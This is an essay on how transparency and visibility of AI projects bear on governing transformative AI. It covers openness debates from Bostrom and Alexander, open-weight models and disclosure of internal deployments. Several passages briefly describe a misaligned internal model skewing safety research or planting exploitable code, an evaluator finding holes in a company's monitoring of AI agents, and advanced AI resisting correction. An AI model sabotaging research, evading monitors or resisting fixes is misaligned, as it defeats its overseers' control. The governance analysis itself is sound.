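# How transparency and visibility of AI development affect the governance of transformative AI

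## What can be seen of an AI project, and by whom

Transparency in AI development is the degree to which people outside an AI project can learn what it is building, how capable its systems are and what its staff do to keep them safe. It is part of AI governance, the study and practice of steering AI through laws, institutions and company rules. Frontier developers are the companies or state projects that build the most capable AI systems of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are among the best known. Frontier developers decide most of what outsiders learn about their work.

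People have argued since the mid-2010s over how much AI developers should show. Some want them to publish their technology, so that no small group ends up controlling it. Others want them to guard technical knowledge, because publishing it helps careless competitors and criminals catch up. Many policy researchers would let governments and auditors inspect developers' work while the public sees less, and a few writers would make nearly all AI research public at once. The dispute can be hard to follow, partly because participants use "open" and "transparent" to mean different things.

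### Transformative AI and two problems

Most participants have in mind something larger than today's products. They are concerned with transformative AI, which includes AI that outperforms people at nearly all tasks. The term comes from the US grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), which defined it in a 2016 post as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The post's longer definition gives three ways to qualify. AI systems could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a change. They could do the jobs that made up most of the world's full-time employment in 2016, or that earned more than half of its wages, for roughly the cost of a human worker. Or the AI could itself be the technology that drives the change, for instance as a means of surveillance or a weapon.

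This standard is looser than those for two better-known terms: artificial general intelligence, which usually means a machine that could do any intellectual task a person can, and superintelligence, which means an intellect far beyond people's in virtually every field. A system that did nothing but speed up science enormously could be transformative without being either. Luke Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, conceded that most people who encounter the short definition misunderstand it. Some writers use a much lower standard and call AI transformative if it is as disruptive as electricity.

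The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), described two problems that very advanced AI raises. The control problem is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to ensure that the people such systems empower use them for the common good. Solving one does not solve the other. For example, an AI system that obeys its owner perfectly would help an owner who wanted to become a dictator.

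Both problems depend on what outsiders know. If nobody outside a company knows that a system exists, only its builders can notice its flaws, and they have money and pride at stake. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) write that a misaligned or compromised model used inside a company could skew safety research, put exploitable weaknesses into code, or corrupt its successor's training data. Outsiders sometimes catch what insiders miss. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

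Voters, courts and legislators cannot object to a use of AI that they have never heard of. A government that wants to intervene also has to know in which project, and roughly when. Bostrom thought it could learn this if projects were open about their capabilities and plans, even if they did not publish their code.

### Four questions about disclosure

Visibility is the ability of someone outside an AI project to learn what it is doing, what its systems can do and how its staff safeguard them. It varies in degree and kind. Bostrom called openness "a vector with multiple dimensions", and pointed out that even the most open laboratories at the time could have gone further, such as by running webcams and microphones around the clock so that outsiders could listen in on management meetings. When people call a project open or closed, they are mostly describing what the developer discloses, to whom,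 when, and whether the recipient can check it.

In *Clopen AI* (2016), the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna divided information about AI projects into technical and strategic. Technical information includes papers, data and source code. Strategic information includes goals, forecasts, timelines and details such as who sits on a company's ethics board.

Technical openness means publishing algorithms, source code, scientific findings or model weights, and it matters which of these a developer publishes. A paper gives other researchers an idea, but Krakovna noted that they may struggle to reproduce the result from the paper alone. Having the code saves them much of that work. Anyone who has the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, can run a copy of it. Developers also hold algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods that make training or running AI more effective.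 Krakovna thought a developer could publish the code that states a system's goals and withhold the code that makes the system good at achieving them.

Outsiders can learn a lot about an AI project from information that would not enable anyone to build a model. Charnock and colleagues propose disclosures about the models that companies use internally, covering capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. A company would report whether a model works for seconds, hours or days before a human steers it, and what share of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews. It would also report who has access, which uses it forbids, and how it responds to incidents. Some of this information would still interest a competitor, especially details about compute, the computing power (mostly specialised chips) that developers use to train and run AI. Charnock and colleagues warn that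 details of how a company divides its compute could give away its research strategy, and that news of a large shift towards internal use could push rivals to speed up.

Information about an AI project could reach the public, the developer's home government, auditors, rival developers and rival states. A developer cannot always choose among these audiences, since rivals can read whatever the public can. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by an expert group for the state's governor, nonetheless argues that policy should often favour public disclosure, because citizens, journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to spot harm. It accepts that a government agency or a certified auditor is sometimes the better recipient. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al., 2025) proposes "targeted transparency", in which a developer gives selected staff and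 government agencies documents about a system's capabilities and safeguards before anyone in the company starts using it.

Some companies already give different readers different versions of a report. Anthropic redacted passages from the public version of its April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, but let its technical staff read them and promised to show them to some external reviewers. METR writes in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic gave it a private version of the August risk report and much other unpublished data.

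Companies' transparency practices serve some audiences better than others. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 400 people about generative AI. They found that 53% of those who build AI products felt that current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 49% of policymakers and 28% of ordinary users. The questions were mostly about products, on topics such as source citations, privacy policies and independent audits, so the survey is only indirect evidence about the visibility of whole projects.

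A developer can disclose something before it trains a model, while it is using the model inside its own organisation, or when it releases the model to customers. The second stage is called internal deployment, and it often happens before or without public release. Stix and colleagues apply the term only to systems available exclusively to the developer. Charnock and colleagues think this is too narrow, because a model can be on sale to the public and also be writing the developer's training code. They include any model that does "privileged tasks" inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure.

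Developers have usually disclosed information about an AI system when they release it. Kwon and Casper, in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), found that regulators require little disclosure about internal development and use, and that most duties begin when a developer releases a system externally. One exception is California's SB 53, which requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Even regular reports lag behind events. The Next Web, in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, noted that the risk report Anthropic published on 14 August 2026 covered the period to 15 July.

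Verification means checking that a company or state is doing what it declared or agreed, without relying on its word. The California group wanted disclosures to be "available, shareable, legible, and verifiable", and verifiability is the hardest of these to achieve. Krakovna observed in 2016 that it is difficult to establish even how much of its technical information a company is sharing. *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, similarly complained that outside organisations had been able to test a new OpenAI model before release but could not establish whether it was safe to release, which left the public relying on OpenAI's word.

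People who cannot see a company's evidence can rely on someone who has seen it, rather than on the company's word. Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) have to do this. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know roughly how much was removed, but have to trust METR about what the missing evidence shows.

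### An invented example

Suppose a company called Larkfield publishes on its website its goals, its board's voting rules, and a paper on how its engineers monitor AI agents, with working code. For four months, an unannounced Larkfield model has been writing much of the code that will train the next one. An auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement has spent three weeks with that model, and the company's home government gets a summary every quarter.

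| | The public, and so rivals | Home government | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals, plans, board rules | Full text | Full text | Full text, plus minutes |
| Safety methods | Paper and code | Paper and code | Paper, code and monitoring logs |
| Abilities of the unannounced model | Nothing until release | Quarterly summary | Three weeks of direct testing |
| Incidents | Nothing | Serious ones | All |
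| Training code | Nothing | Nothing | Selected parts |
| Weights | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Compute | Total number of chips | Total number of chips | Share that goes to internal use |

Larkfield's spokesman could truthfully call it open by pointing to the first two rows, and a critic could truthfully disagree by pointing to the third. A rival state sees what the public sees, plus anything its spies learn.

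The row on safety methods is easy to misread. Anyone can run the published monitoring code and confirm that it works, but only the auditor, who has the logs, can confirm that Larkfield runs it on the unannounced model. The answers also change over time. The public will learn what the model can do when Larkfield releases it, at least four months after the model began to shape its successor.

### Seeing the project and understanding the model

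AI researchers also use "transparency" in a different sense, to mean understanding how a model reaches its outputs. Interpretability research examines a model's internal representations and the logic of its decisions. Smith and colleagues place this at the "model level" and distinguish it from "upstream" transparency about the data, computing resources and labour that go into a model before training. They also place downloadable weights at the model level, so the two senses partly overlap.

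Still, a model can easily be well understood when outsiders see little of the project, or poorly understood when they see a lot. Larkfield's scientists might understand their unannounced model completely and tell nobody that it exists. Or Larkfield could admit inspectors to every meeting while no one there, including the inspectors, could explain why the model gives the answers it does.

A developer can disclose only what it knows, which limits what visibility can achieve. Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), reported on an unreleased Anthropic model that appeared more powerful than the company's best public one. Anthropic admitted it was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer detected gains in capability. An auditor with full access to the company's files would have lacked the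 same evidence.

### From 2015 to late 2026

In 2015 the leading laboratories published most of their work. By late 2026 they hold unreleased models stronger than their public ones and use them for their own research. Some dates along the way:

- **2015:** Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly present their latest work at conferences and post it online, sometimes with source code, by Bostrom's account of the period. OpenAI starts up in December with openness in its name.
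- **14 February 2019:** OpenAI announces GPT-2, a model that writes coherent paragraphs, in *Better language models and their implications*, and opts for a staged release.
- **2024 to 2025:** Developers' average score on a Stanford index of 100 transparency indicators falls by 17 points, according to Smith and colleagues.
- **February to March 2026:** Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI give METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.
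- **26 March 2026:** Fortune (2026) reveals that Anthropic is testing an unreleased model, Mythos, after the company leaves what appears to be a draft announcement in a publicly accessible data store.
- **7 April 2026:** Anthropic describes Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model to date, in a detailed *System Card* (2026).
- **14 August 2026:** Anthropic discloses Model 2, which its staff use heavily and which it has no plans to release.
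- **5 November 2026:** METR publishes its assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research.

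## The case for publishing AI technology

People who want AI developers to publish their technology mostly give two reasons. If everyone has the technology, no company or government can monopolise it. And if anyone can examine it, more people will look for its flaws, so somebody is more likely to find them. OpenAI's founders started from the fear of monopoly. Today's defenders of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, make both arguments and add others about price and privacy.

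### OpenAI's founding argument

In May 2015 Sam Altman, of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk to say that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

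OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges and Altman and Musk as co-chairs. In the announcement, OpenAI (2015) said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents. It wanted AI to be an extension of individual human wills, distributed "as broadly and evenly" as possible. The original wording was more guarded, including the word "safely", which is missing from the version now on OpenAI's site. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced a press release with the phrase "as is possible safely", and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words a day later.

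Altman went further in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander quoted it at length in *Should AI Be Open?*, a reply he published on Slate Star Codex six days after the announcement. Altman expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence eventually, and said that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. When Levy asked whether this would help a "Dr. Evil", Altman answered that most people are good and together keep the bad ones in check, and that many AIs would do the same. He was more afraid of a single AI far more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or fell into the wrong hands. Musk also thought that many AIs were probably better than a few.

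This argument about the balance of power holds only if widely available AIs are roughly as capable as the best one, and if people defending themselves with AI can stop people attacking with it.

### The case for open weights in 2026

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the launch prompted technology companies to campaign against restrictions on such models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others signed a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), and Microsoft eventually counted more than 270 signatories. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) notes that OpenAI signed late.

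Much of the letter is about business. With open weights, a hospital or start-up can build on an advanced model without training one, keep its data on its own machines and avoid dependence on one supplier. The part relevant to transformative AI is about security. The signers argue that closed models can fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They want many researchers to probe models for weaknesses and defenders to have models as capable as the attackers'. They concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace.

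Many of the signers would profit from cheap models. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by a researcher who builds such models, lists commercial interest as one of four motives for supporting openness. Companies that sell chips or cloud services gain when the models that run on them are cheap. The other motives are scientific progress, fear of concentrated power, and a belief that nobody should control the most powerful technologies.

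Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, gives a concrete example of the argument about power in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026). Gladstein imagines a dissident planning a protest overnight. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her questions and a government can demand them, but neither can if she runs a downloaded model on her own computer. Gladstein admits that models small enough for a phone are still too weak to run the AI agents that activists need.

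The signers rely on a comparison with open-source software that is weaker than it seems. A programmer can find a faulty line by reading source code, but researchers can't read weights that way and mostly discover what a model will do by running it. Software maintainers can also publish a fix that careful users install, but an attacker who prefers the flawed version of a model can keep it.

### Alexander's reply

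Alexander's 2015 essay opens with a parable. Some elites in the 1920s fear that one nation will monopolise the atomic bomb, so their physicists invent a bomb that needs no uranium and that anyone can make from car parts. If the builder makes a mistake, the bomb blows up a hemisphere. The elites send the instructions to every household, and both hemispheres are destroyed within a week.

His argument imagines two AI builders. "Dr. Good" understands that a badly designed AI could escape human control, and will test his for as long as necessary. "Dr. Amoral" just wants to finish first. Because testing takes time, Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. The hope is that the best researchers will join Dr. Good and give him a lead. But if Dr. Good publishes his discoveries, Dr. Amoral can download them, skip the tests and switch the machine on. The most careless person in the world then sets the pace, because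 he is always the first to make full use of the latest design. Bostrom later made a related argument that openness makes races closer.

How much this matters depends on how quickly AI improves. If it passes human level slowly, many groups will have roughly equal systems and time to adjust them, and Alexander agreed that OpenAI's plan made most sense in that case. He worried about a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump from modest to superhuman ability. He pointed out that evolution needed millions of years to produce hominids with spears, but getting from spears to nuclear weapons took only tens of thousands. AI researchers might likewise need a few basic principles to reach the level of a cow, and then mostly more simulated neurons to go further. There would then be little time between the first useful AI and one that nobody could follow, so it would hardly matter who had a copy.

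The case for publishing also assumes that someone can control a powerful AI. Programs rarely work as intended the first time, and developers fix them after they fail. A system more capable than its developers might resist being fixed. Developers would therefore have to do their testing on weaker systems, before the jump to more capable ones, and publication takes away the time to do so.

Alexander thought openness was a good idea if progress is slow and control is easy, and a terrible one if progress is sudden and control is hard. If progress is sudden but control is easy, he would still not publish, because a Dr. Evil could then actually use the result. He said much less about slow progress with hard control, which is arguably the closest match to the decade since. Capabilities have grown over years, and developers still cannot guarantee how their models will behave. Under those conditions,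 openness gives careless users each new capability some months after careful developers get it, rather than ending the race at once. Society can learn from the accidents, provided none is too large to recover from.

Alexander also thought the benefits of publishing were small. He argued that governments had restrained Microsoft and could restrain an AI monopolist. Copying software costs almost nothing, so he did not expect the rich to keep AI to themselves. If a company could overpower the state before officials noticed, that would be a hard takeoff, in which OpenAI's plan would fail anyway. He considered even rule by Google trivial compared with human extinction.

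### Answers to Alexander

The claim that the benefits are small is the easiest to dispute. Alexander treated government as the check on private power, but Gladstein's dissident needs protection from her government. A government also can't stop a dangerous project it doesn't know about. And the less severe of two disasters may still deserve more attention, because it may be much more likely.

Alexander's careless person also needs hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's latest model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer, and training a rival model takes much more computing power than running this one. Few organisations could therefore use published frontier research straight away. The need for hardware reduces the risk but does not remove it, because some of those organisations may be careless, and because anyone who downloads finished weights does not need to train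 a model.

Altman's claim that many AIs would contain the bad ones is harder to judge. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, addressed the 2026 version of it in Anthropic's reply to the open letter. He agreed that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, and said he had never wanted to ban them. But he doubted that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. For example, he feared that a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years. He wanted all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to undergo mandatory safety tests before release.

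Critics had accused Amodei's company, which sells closed models, of protecting its business, but his example still shows a real weakness in Altman's argument. Having more defenders than attackers helps when the defenders can act about as fast, as they sometimes can when software needs a patch. It helps much less when the defence is a vaccine that factories have to make and clinics have to deliver. A few writers would instead deal with the careless user by publishing the research under a treaty that restricts access to the weights.

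### From Sutskever's email to GPT-2

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, largely agreed with Alexander. A correspondent had sent Alexander's essay to Musk and asked for counter-arguments, and Musk had forwarded the message to colleagues at OpenAI. On 2 January 2016 Sutskever wrote to Musk, Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer. In the passage Willison reproduces, he accepted that if a hard takeoff occurred, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with enough hardware.

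He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that "open" meant everyone should benefit from the results, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" for the time being, because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". Alexander had similarly wondered if OpenAI hoped to win over academics and open-source programmers.

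OpenAI published the exchange in March 2024, during its dispute with Musk. Until then, outsiders knew about Altman's promise that everything would be available to everyone, but they could not have known that his research director proposed ending it three weeks later. In Krakovna's terms, OpenAI was sharing technical information and withholding strategic information. A researcher who joined in 2016 because of the openness would have wanted to know about that email much more than about any piece of code.

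The change became visible with GPT-2 in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk, so it published a paper and a much smaller version and withheld the full one. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. A staged release gives others time to study a weaker model before the stronger one arrives, but it works only as long as no one else releases an equivalent first. OpenAI did release another open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August 2025.

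### How far open models trail closed ones

In late 2026, open models are months behind closed ones. If they were years behind, they would neither break up a monopoly nor help a careless user much. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days before the release of each open model's weights a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a broad index of capability. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. On 3 December it was still the best open model, and it was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind at its release.

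Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry finds a lag of six to seven months in hacking skills (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

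The distance to the true frontier is greater than any of these figures. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and outsiders cannot tell how much earlier.

A lag of a few months gives some support to both sides. No company keeps a publicly available capability to itself for long, which is what OpenAI's founders wanted. But a careful developer has only months to prepare before anyone can download something similar, while Alexander's Dr. Good wanted years. If progress sped up sharply, the same lag would mean a much larger gap in capability, and the balance of power that Altman hoped for would be harder to keep.

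### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to publish a strong model while limiting its dangerous skills. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data so that the release would not extend what freely available models could do.

Moonshot measured the effect of the cuts on its own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%, so the cuts doubled the failure rate. But the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3%, so the public still received a far better hacking tool than the one Moonshot had released in the summer. On other tasks, the released model stayed close to the frontier. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against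 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

Competition limits what such restraint can achieve. On the same hacking test, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 85.7%, so an attacker could download that one instead. Someone with suitable data and enough chips could also try to train the missing skill back into Kimi.

### What released weights show

When Moonshot announced the model in October, Maier (2026) observed in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside the company could check its figures until it released the weights. Since 4 November, outsiders have been able to run hacking tests on the released model. They still cannot check the 90.5% score, because Moonshot did not release the version that achieved it. They also cannot tell from the weights which documents the company removed.

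Published weights let a researcher test a model without the developer's permission, look inside it, and alter it to see what changes. She can also repeat a test a year later on exactly the same model, because the company cannot replace or withdraw her copy. Some evaluators can work without published weights. The British and American government institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) while the weights were still due for release. But an evaluator who depends on a company for access can lose it, and most researchers never get it.

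Publishing a model's weights reveals little about how the developer made it. Lambert reserves the term "open source" for releases that include the training data and code as well as the weights, such as the OLMo models from the research institute Ai2. Few prominent developers release all of these. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full account of training data required by the standard definition of open-source AI. In July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, and nobody can settle that by examining the weights, which would look the same whichever chips had produced them.

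Open weights also make a model's users harder to monitor. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block accounts and report incidents. No one can do this for a copy on a private machine. Gladstein values open models for this privacy, which protects dissidents but also criminals planning cyberattacks.

Suppose Larkfield, the invented company, released the weights of its unannounced model. The public could measure abilities that only the auditor and the government had known about. But it would not learn that the model had been writing its successor's training code for four months, how often the model had caused trouble, or whether anyone had been running the monitoring software. It would also learn nothing about the successor. Developers choose which models to publish, and Amodei warned that the most dangerous model may be one that a state trains in secret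 and gives only to its army and security services.

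## The case for keeping technical knowledge guarded

Alexander worried most about a sudden jump in what AI can do, but Bostrom's argument against publishing depends less on one. He argues that publishing brings competing developers closer together. If several are close when the first superintelligent system comes within reach, the leader risks losing its place if it stops to make its system safe. His paper appeared in 2016 as a technical report of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which he directed, and in 2017 as a journal article. Writers on national security have since added that a developer can lose its lead to spies without publishing anything.

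Bostrom mostly used "openness" to mean releasing source code and publishing algorithms and scientific ideas promptly. He thought almost any increase in openness would be good in the near term, because free software spreads quickly and talented researchers prefer employers who let them publish. The longer-term economic effects are less clear. A company that cannot profit from its ideas may spend less on finding them, although some companies do open research anyway, to keep up their staff's skills or to sell something, such as consulting, that free software makes more valuable. His best guess was that progress would speed up somewhat if one developer chose to publish more. He could not say whether a law forcing everyone to publish would have the same effect.

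His doubts were about the long term, when he thought openness could affect the control problem and the political problem by speeding up AI development, tightening the race to build it, or involving more outsiders.

### Faster progress

If publishing speeds up AI, superintelligence arrives sooner, and whether that is good depends on how much weight we give to people alive today relative to future generations. Almost 1% of the people alive die each year, so if superintelligence really would cut the death rate, even a short delay is harmful to someone who puts those people first. Someone who gives future generations equal weight has little reason to hurry and should care mainly about avoiding a catastrophe that would prevent those generations from existing.

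Faster progress also leaves less time to solve the control problem. Bostrom thought safety research could also fall behind capabilities research, because safety researchers would probably share most of their results anyway and so would gain less from a general move towards openness. But he thought an earlier superintelligence might prevent other disasters, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. He found the effect on the political problem hard to gauge, because it depends on how world politics changes over several decades.

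He gave all of this little weight, because he doubted that somewhat more openness would change the speed of progress by much.

### A closer race

Developers differ in their algorithms, compute and data. Once they all have the same algorithms, only compute and data separate them, so more of them will be close to the lead in the final stage of development. Bostrom took this effect much more seriously.

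Engineers may be unable to design some safety controls until they know how the finished system works. Bostrom imagined a case in which this work takes six months after everything else is functioning. A developer with a nine-month lead could finish it and still be three months ahead, but one with a two-month lead would have four months of work left when a rival caught up. It would then have to skip the rest or let a possibly less careful developer go first.

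A developer can lose much of its lead over competitors by publishing its algorithms. If seven months of a nine-month lead came from better algorithms and two from having more chips, publishing the algorithms would leave the developer two months ahead.

A short lead does no harm if every rival would also stop for six months, but it becomes less likely that all of them would as their number grows. If each rival independently has a 10% chance of continuing without safeguards, the chance that at least one does so is 27% with three rivals and 88% with twenty. Bostrom made the same point without numbers, and added that a larger group would find it harder to agree on restraint.

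Epoch AI found that open-weight models lag closed models by an average of four months, which is already less than the six months in Bostrom's example. The leaders' real lead is longer, however, because they also have unreleased models.

The same reasoning applies to safety measures that make a system less effective. Bostrom's example was a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A pause delays a developer by six months once, but a handicap lasts as long as the developer keeps the safeguard. If a project's effective computing power grew tenfold every year, a hundredfold slowdown would cancel two years of growth, so only a developer more than two years ahead could accept it and still have the most capable system.

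Bostrom hoped that such a handicap would be temporary. The leader could use the slow, safe system until engineers found a design that was both safe and fast. If no such design existed, it could secure a worldwide arrangement that stopped anyone from launching the faster kind, but either plan would require a comfortable lead.

The political effects of a closer race are less clear. Bostrom granted Musk's point that openness makes a small group less likely to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. But he thought openness would also make a "singleton" less likely. This is his term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which could be a dictatorship or a body that represents everyone. He feared that without one, nobody could manage a technology that favours attack over defence. If a cheap engineered microbe could devastate the natural environment and defences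 remained too expensive, each additional independent group able to make it would increase the chance that one of them released it. Amodei's virus example, ten years later, has the same structure.

Openness could strengthen or weaken those who are already powerful. If algorithms are public and compute is scarce, governments and rich companies gain, because they can buy or control the chips. If chips are plentiful and only one idea is missing, a small group has a better chance than it would under secrecy. Bostrom illustrated this with a model he admitted was unrealistically simple. In the model, building an AI takes *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of *r* per year. One researcher working for *y* years finds a given idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−ry), and a group of *n* researchers finds it with probability *q* = 1 − e^(−rny). If everyone works in secret,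 the group and the lone researcher must each find all the ideas themselves, so the group is (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to succeed.

If each researcher finds a given idea at a rate of 0.01 per year, then over ten years a lone researcher has about a 10% chance of finding it and a group of ten has about a 63% chance. If building the AI requires three such ideas, the group is about 290 times as likely as the lone researcher to build it, but less than seven times as likely if two of the three are already public.

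Altman had hoped that many AIs would keep the bad ones in check. Bostrom answered that having many AIs would not necessarily help people, just as having many competing humans did little to help the other hominid species that lived alongside them. Openness might even weaken the check, since developers who build on the same published code may produce AIs that share a flaw and fail together.

He concluded that a closer race was bad for the control problem, and probably bad for the political problem too if the main aim is to avoid human extinction or something comparable. People who care mostly about those now alive could reasonably disagree. Superintelligence might create so much wealth that going from no share to a small one would matter far more to a person than going from a small share to a large one, and a closer race makes it more likely that everyone gets something.

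### More outsiders involved

Secrecy keeps outside experts from making a system either safer or more powerful, but Bostrom gave two reasons to think it hinders safety work more. One is self-deception. A developer who overrates a system's abilities will soon see it fail, whereas one who overrates its safety may not find out until something goes badly wrong. Bostrom compared this to the dispute over experiments that make flu viruses more transmissible, in which epidemiologists outside the field questioned the judgement of the flu researchers doing the work.

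The other reason is that outsiders are more likely to spend their effort on safety. Everyone benefits from safety, but the developer's staff have more private reasons than outsiders do to work on performance. The argument reverses if the staff are exceptionally altruistic, because less conscientious outsiders would lower the share of effort spent on safety. Bostrom warned that most groups will believe they are exceptionally altruistic whether or not they are.

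Outsiders can also prepare better if they know what is coming. To do so, they need to know about projects' capabilities and plans, but not their code. He judged that this foresight would help with the control problem, because people would invest more in safety when they could see that the danger was high. He was less sure about the political problem but thought that foresight spread across many groups was probably better than foresight confined to a few.

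### What Bostrom would disclose

Since the effects differ so much, Bostrom gave a separate verdict on each kind of openness.

| What a developer shows | Control problem | Political problem | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Leader less able to pause or accept a slower system | Monopoly less likely, worldwide coordination harder | Mostly good while advanced AI is far off, dangerous near the end |
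| Safety methods and risk analysis | More people find and fix flaws | No effect that he names | Good, if it gives away little else |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Better planning, but possibly a more dangerous race | More foresight, easier nationalisation | Mixed |
| Goals, plans and governance | More trust, less pressure to cut corners on safety | Helps projects whose goals many people share | Generally good |

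A developer can follow these verdicts only if it can tell the categories apart. A paper on how to monitor an AI agent may reveal how the agent works, which is why Bostrom attached a condition to sharing safety methods.

Disclosing capabilities is the difficult case because the same announcement reaches the people who need to prepare and the people who might race. In a formal model that Bostrom built with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, teams' knowledge of their rivals' progress made a race more dangerous even when it gave them no technical help. A developer could instead tell only selected groups. Without taking a side, Bostrom expected some experts to favour this. They might think, for example, that public involvement in Europe's debate over genetically modified crops had held up useful technology. He expected supporters of direct democracy to reply that programmers, executives and officials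 should not settle such questions among themselves.

Visibility also affects who owns the technology. Openness about capabilities makes nationalisation easier because a government can see where and when to intervene. Larkfield's home government would learn from the company's quarterly summaries that an unannounced model was already writing the next one's code, and that might be the moment to step in. Publishing science and code makes nationalisation harder because it spreads the technology across many groups, some of them abroad, and leaves less for a government to seize. A company that feared nationalisation would therefore have a reason to publish its code and hide its capabilities, which is nearly the reverse of what Bostrom recommends for the late stages. Whether nationalisation would be good depends, in his view, on who would otherwise control the AI.

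### Openness that a developer can reverse

A developer might try to get the benefits of both openness and secrecy by publishing now and stopping later. Bostrom reasoned that if superintelligence is far off, most of what the developer publishes today would have spread anyway by the time the race gets close, so it loses little by publishing early.

A developer that can stop publishing has not really promised to share anything. Openness is appealing partly because it could ease the pressure on rivals to race. A company that expects to share in the benefits even if it comes second has less reason to cut corners to come first. But if it knows that the leader can stop sharing just before it succeeds, it has as much reason to hurry as before.

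OpenAI did roughly what Bostrom described, and its research director planned to do so within weeks of its founding. According to the thread that Internal Tech Emails reproduced, Demis Hassabis sent Musk Alexander's essay, which prompted Sutskever's email about becoming less open. Hassabis led DeepMind, which belonged to Google, the company Altman did not want to build AI first. A credible promise to share might have calmed a rival like him. OpenAI (2024) cited Sutskever's email as proof that Musk "understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI".

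A developer cannot take back what it has published. Bostrom noted that if closing is harder than opening, a developer that starts out closed has more freedom to change its policy later. He suggested other ways for rivals to reassure one another, including joint research ventures and owning shares in each other's companies. Cross-ownership makes a promise to share more believable, because a company that loses the race still owns part of the winner.

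### Theft of weights and secrets

Bostrom's argument assumes that a developer will keep its lead if it doesn't publish its methods. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, disputed this in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that American developers had such weak security that their research was in effect available to China.

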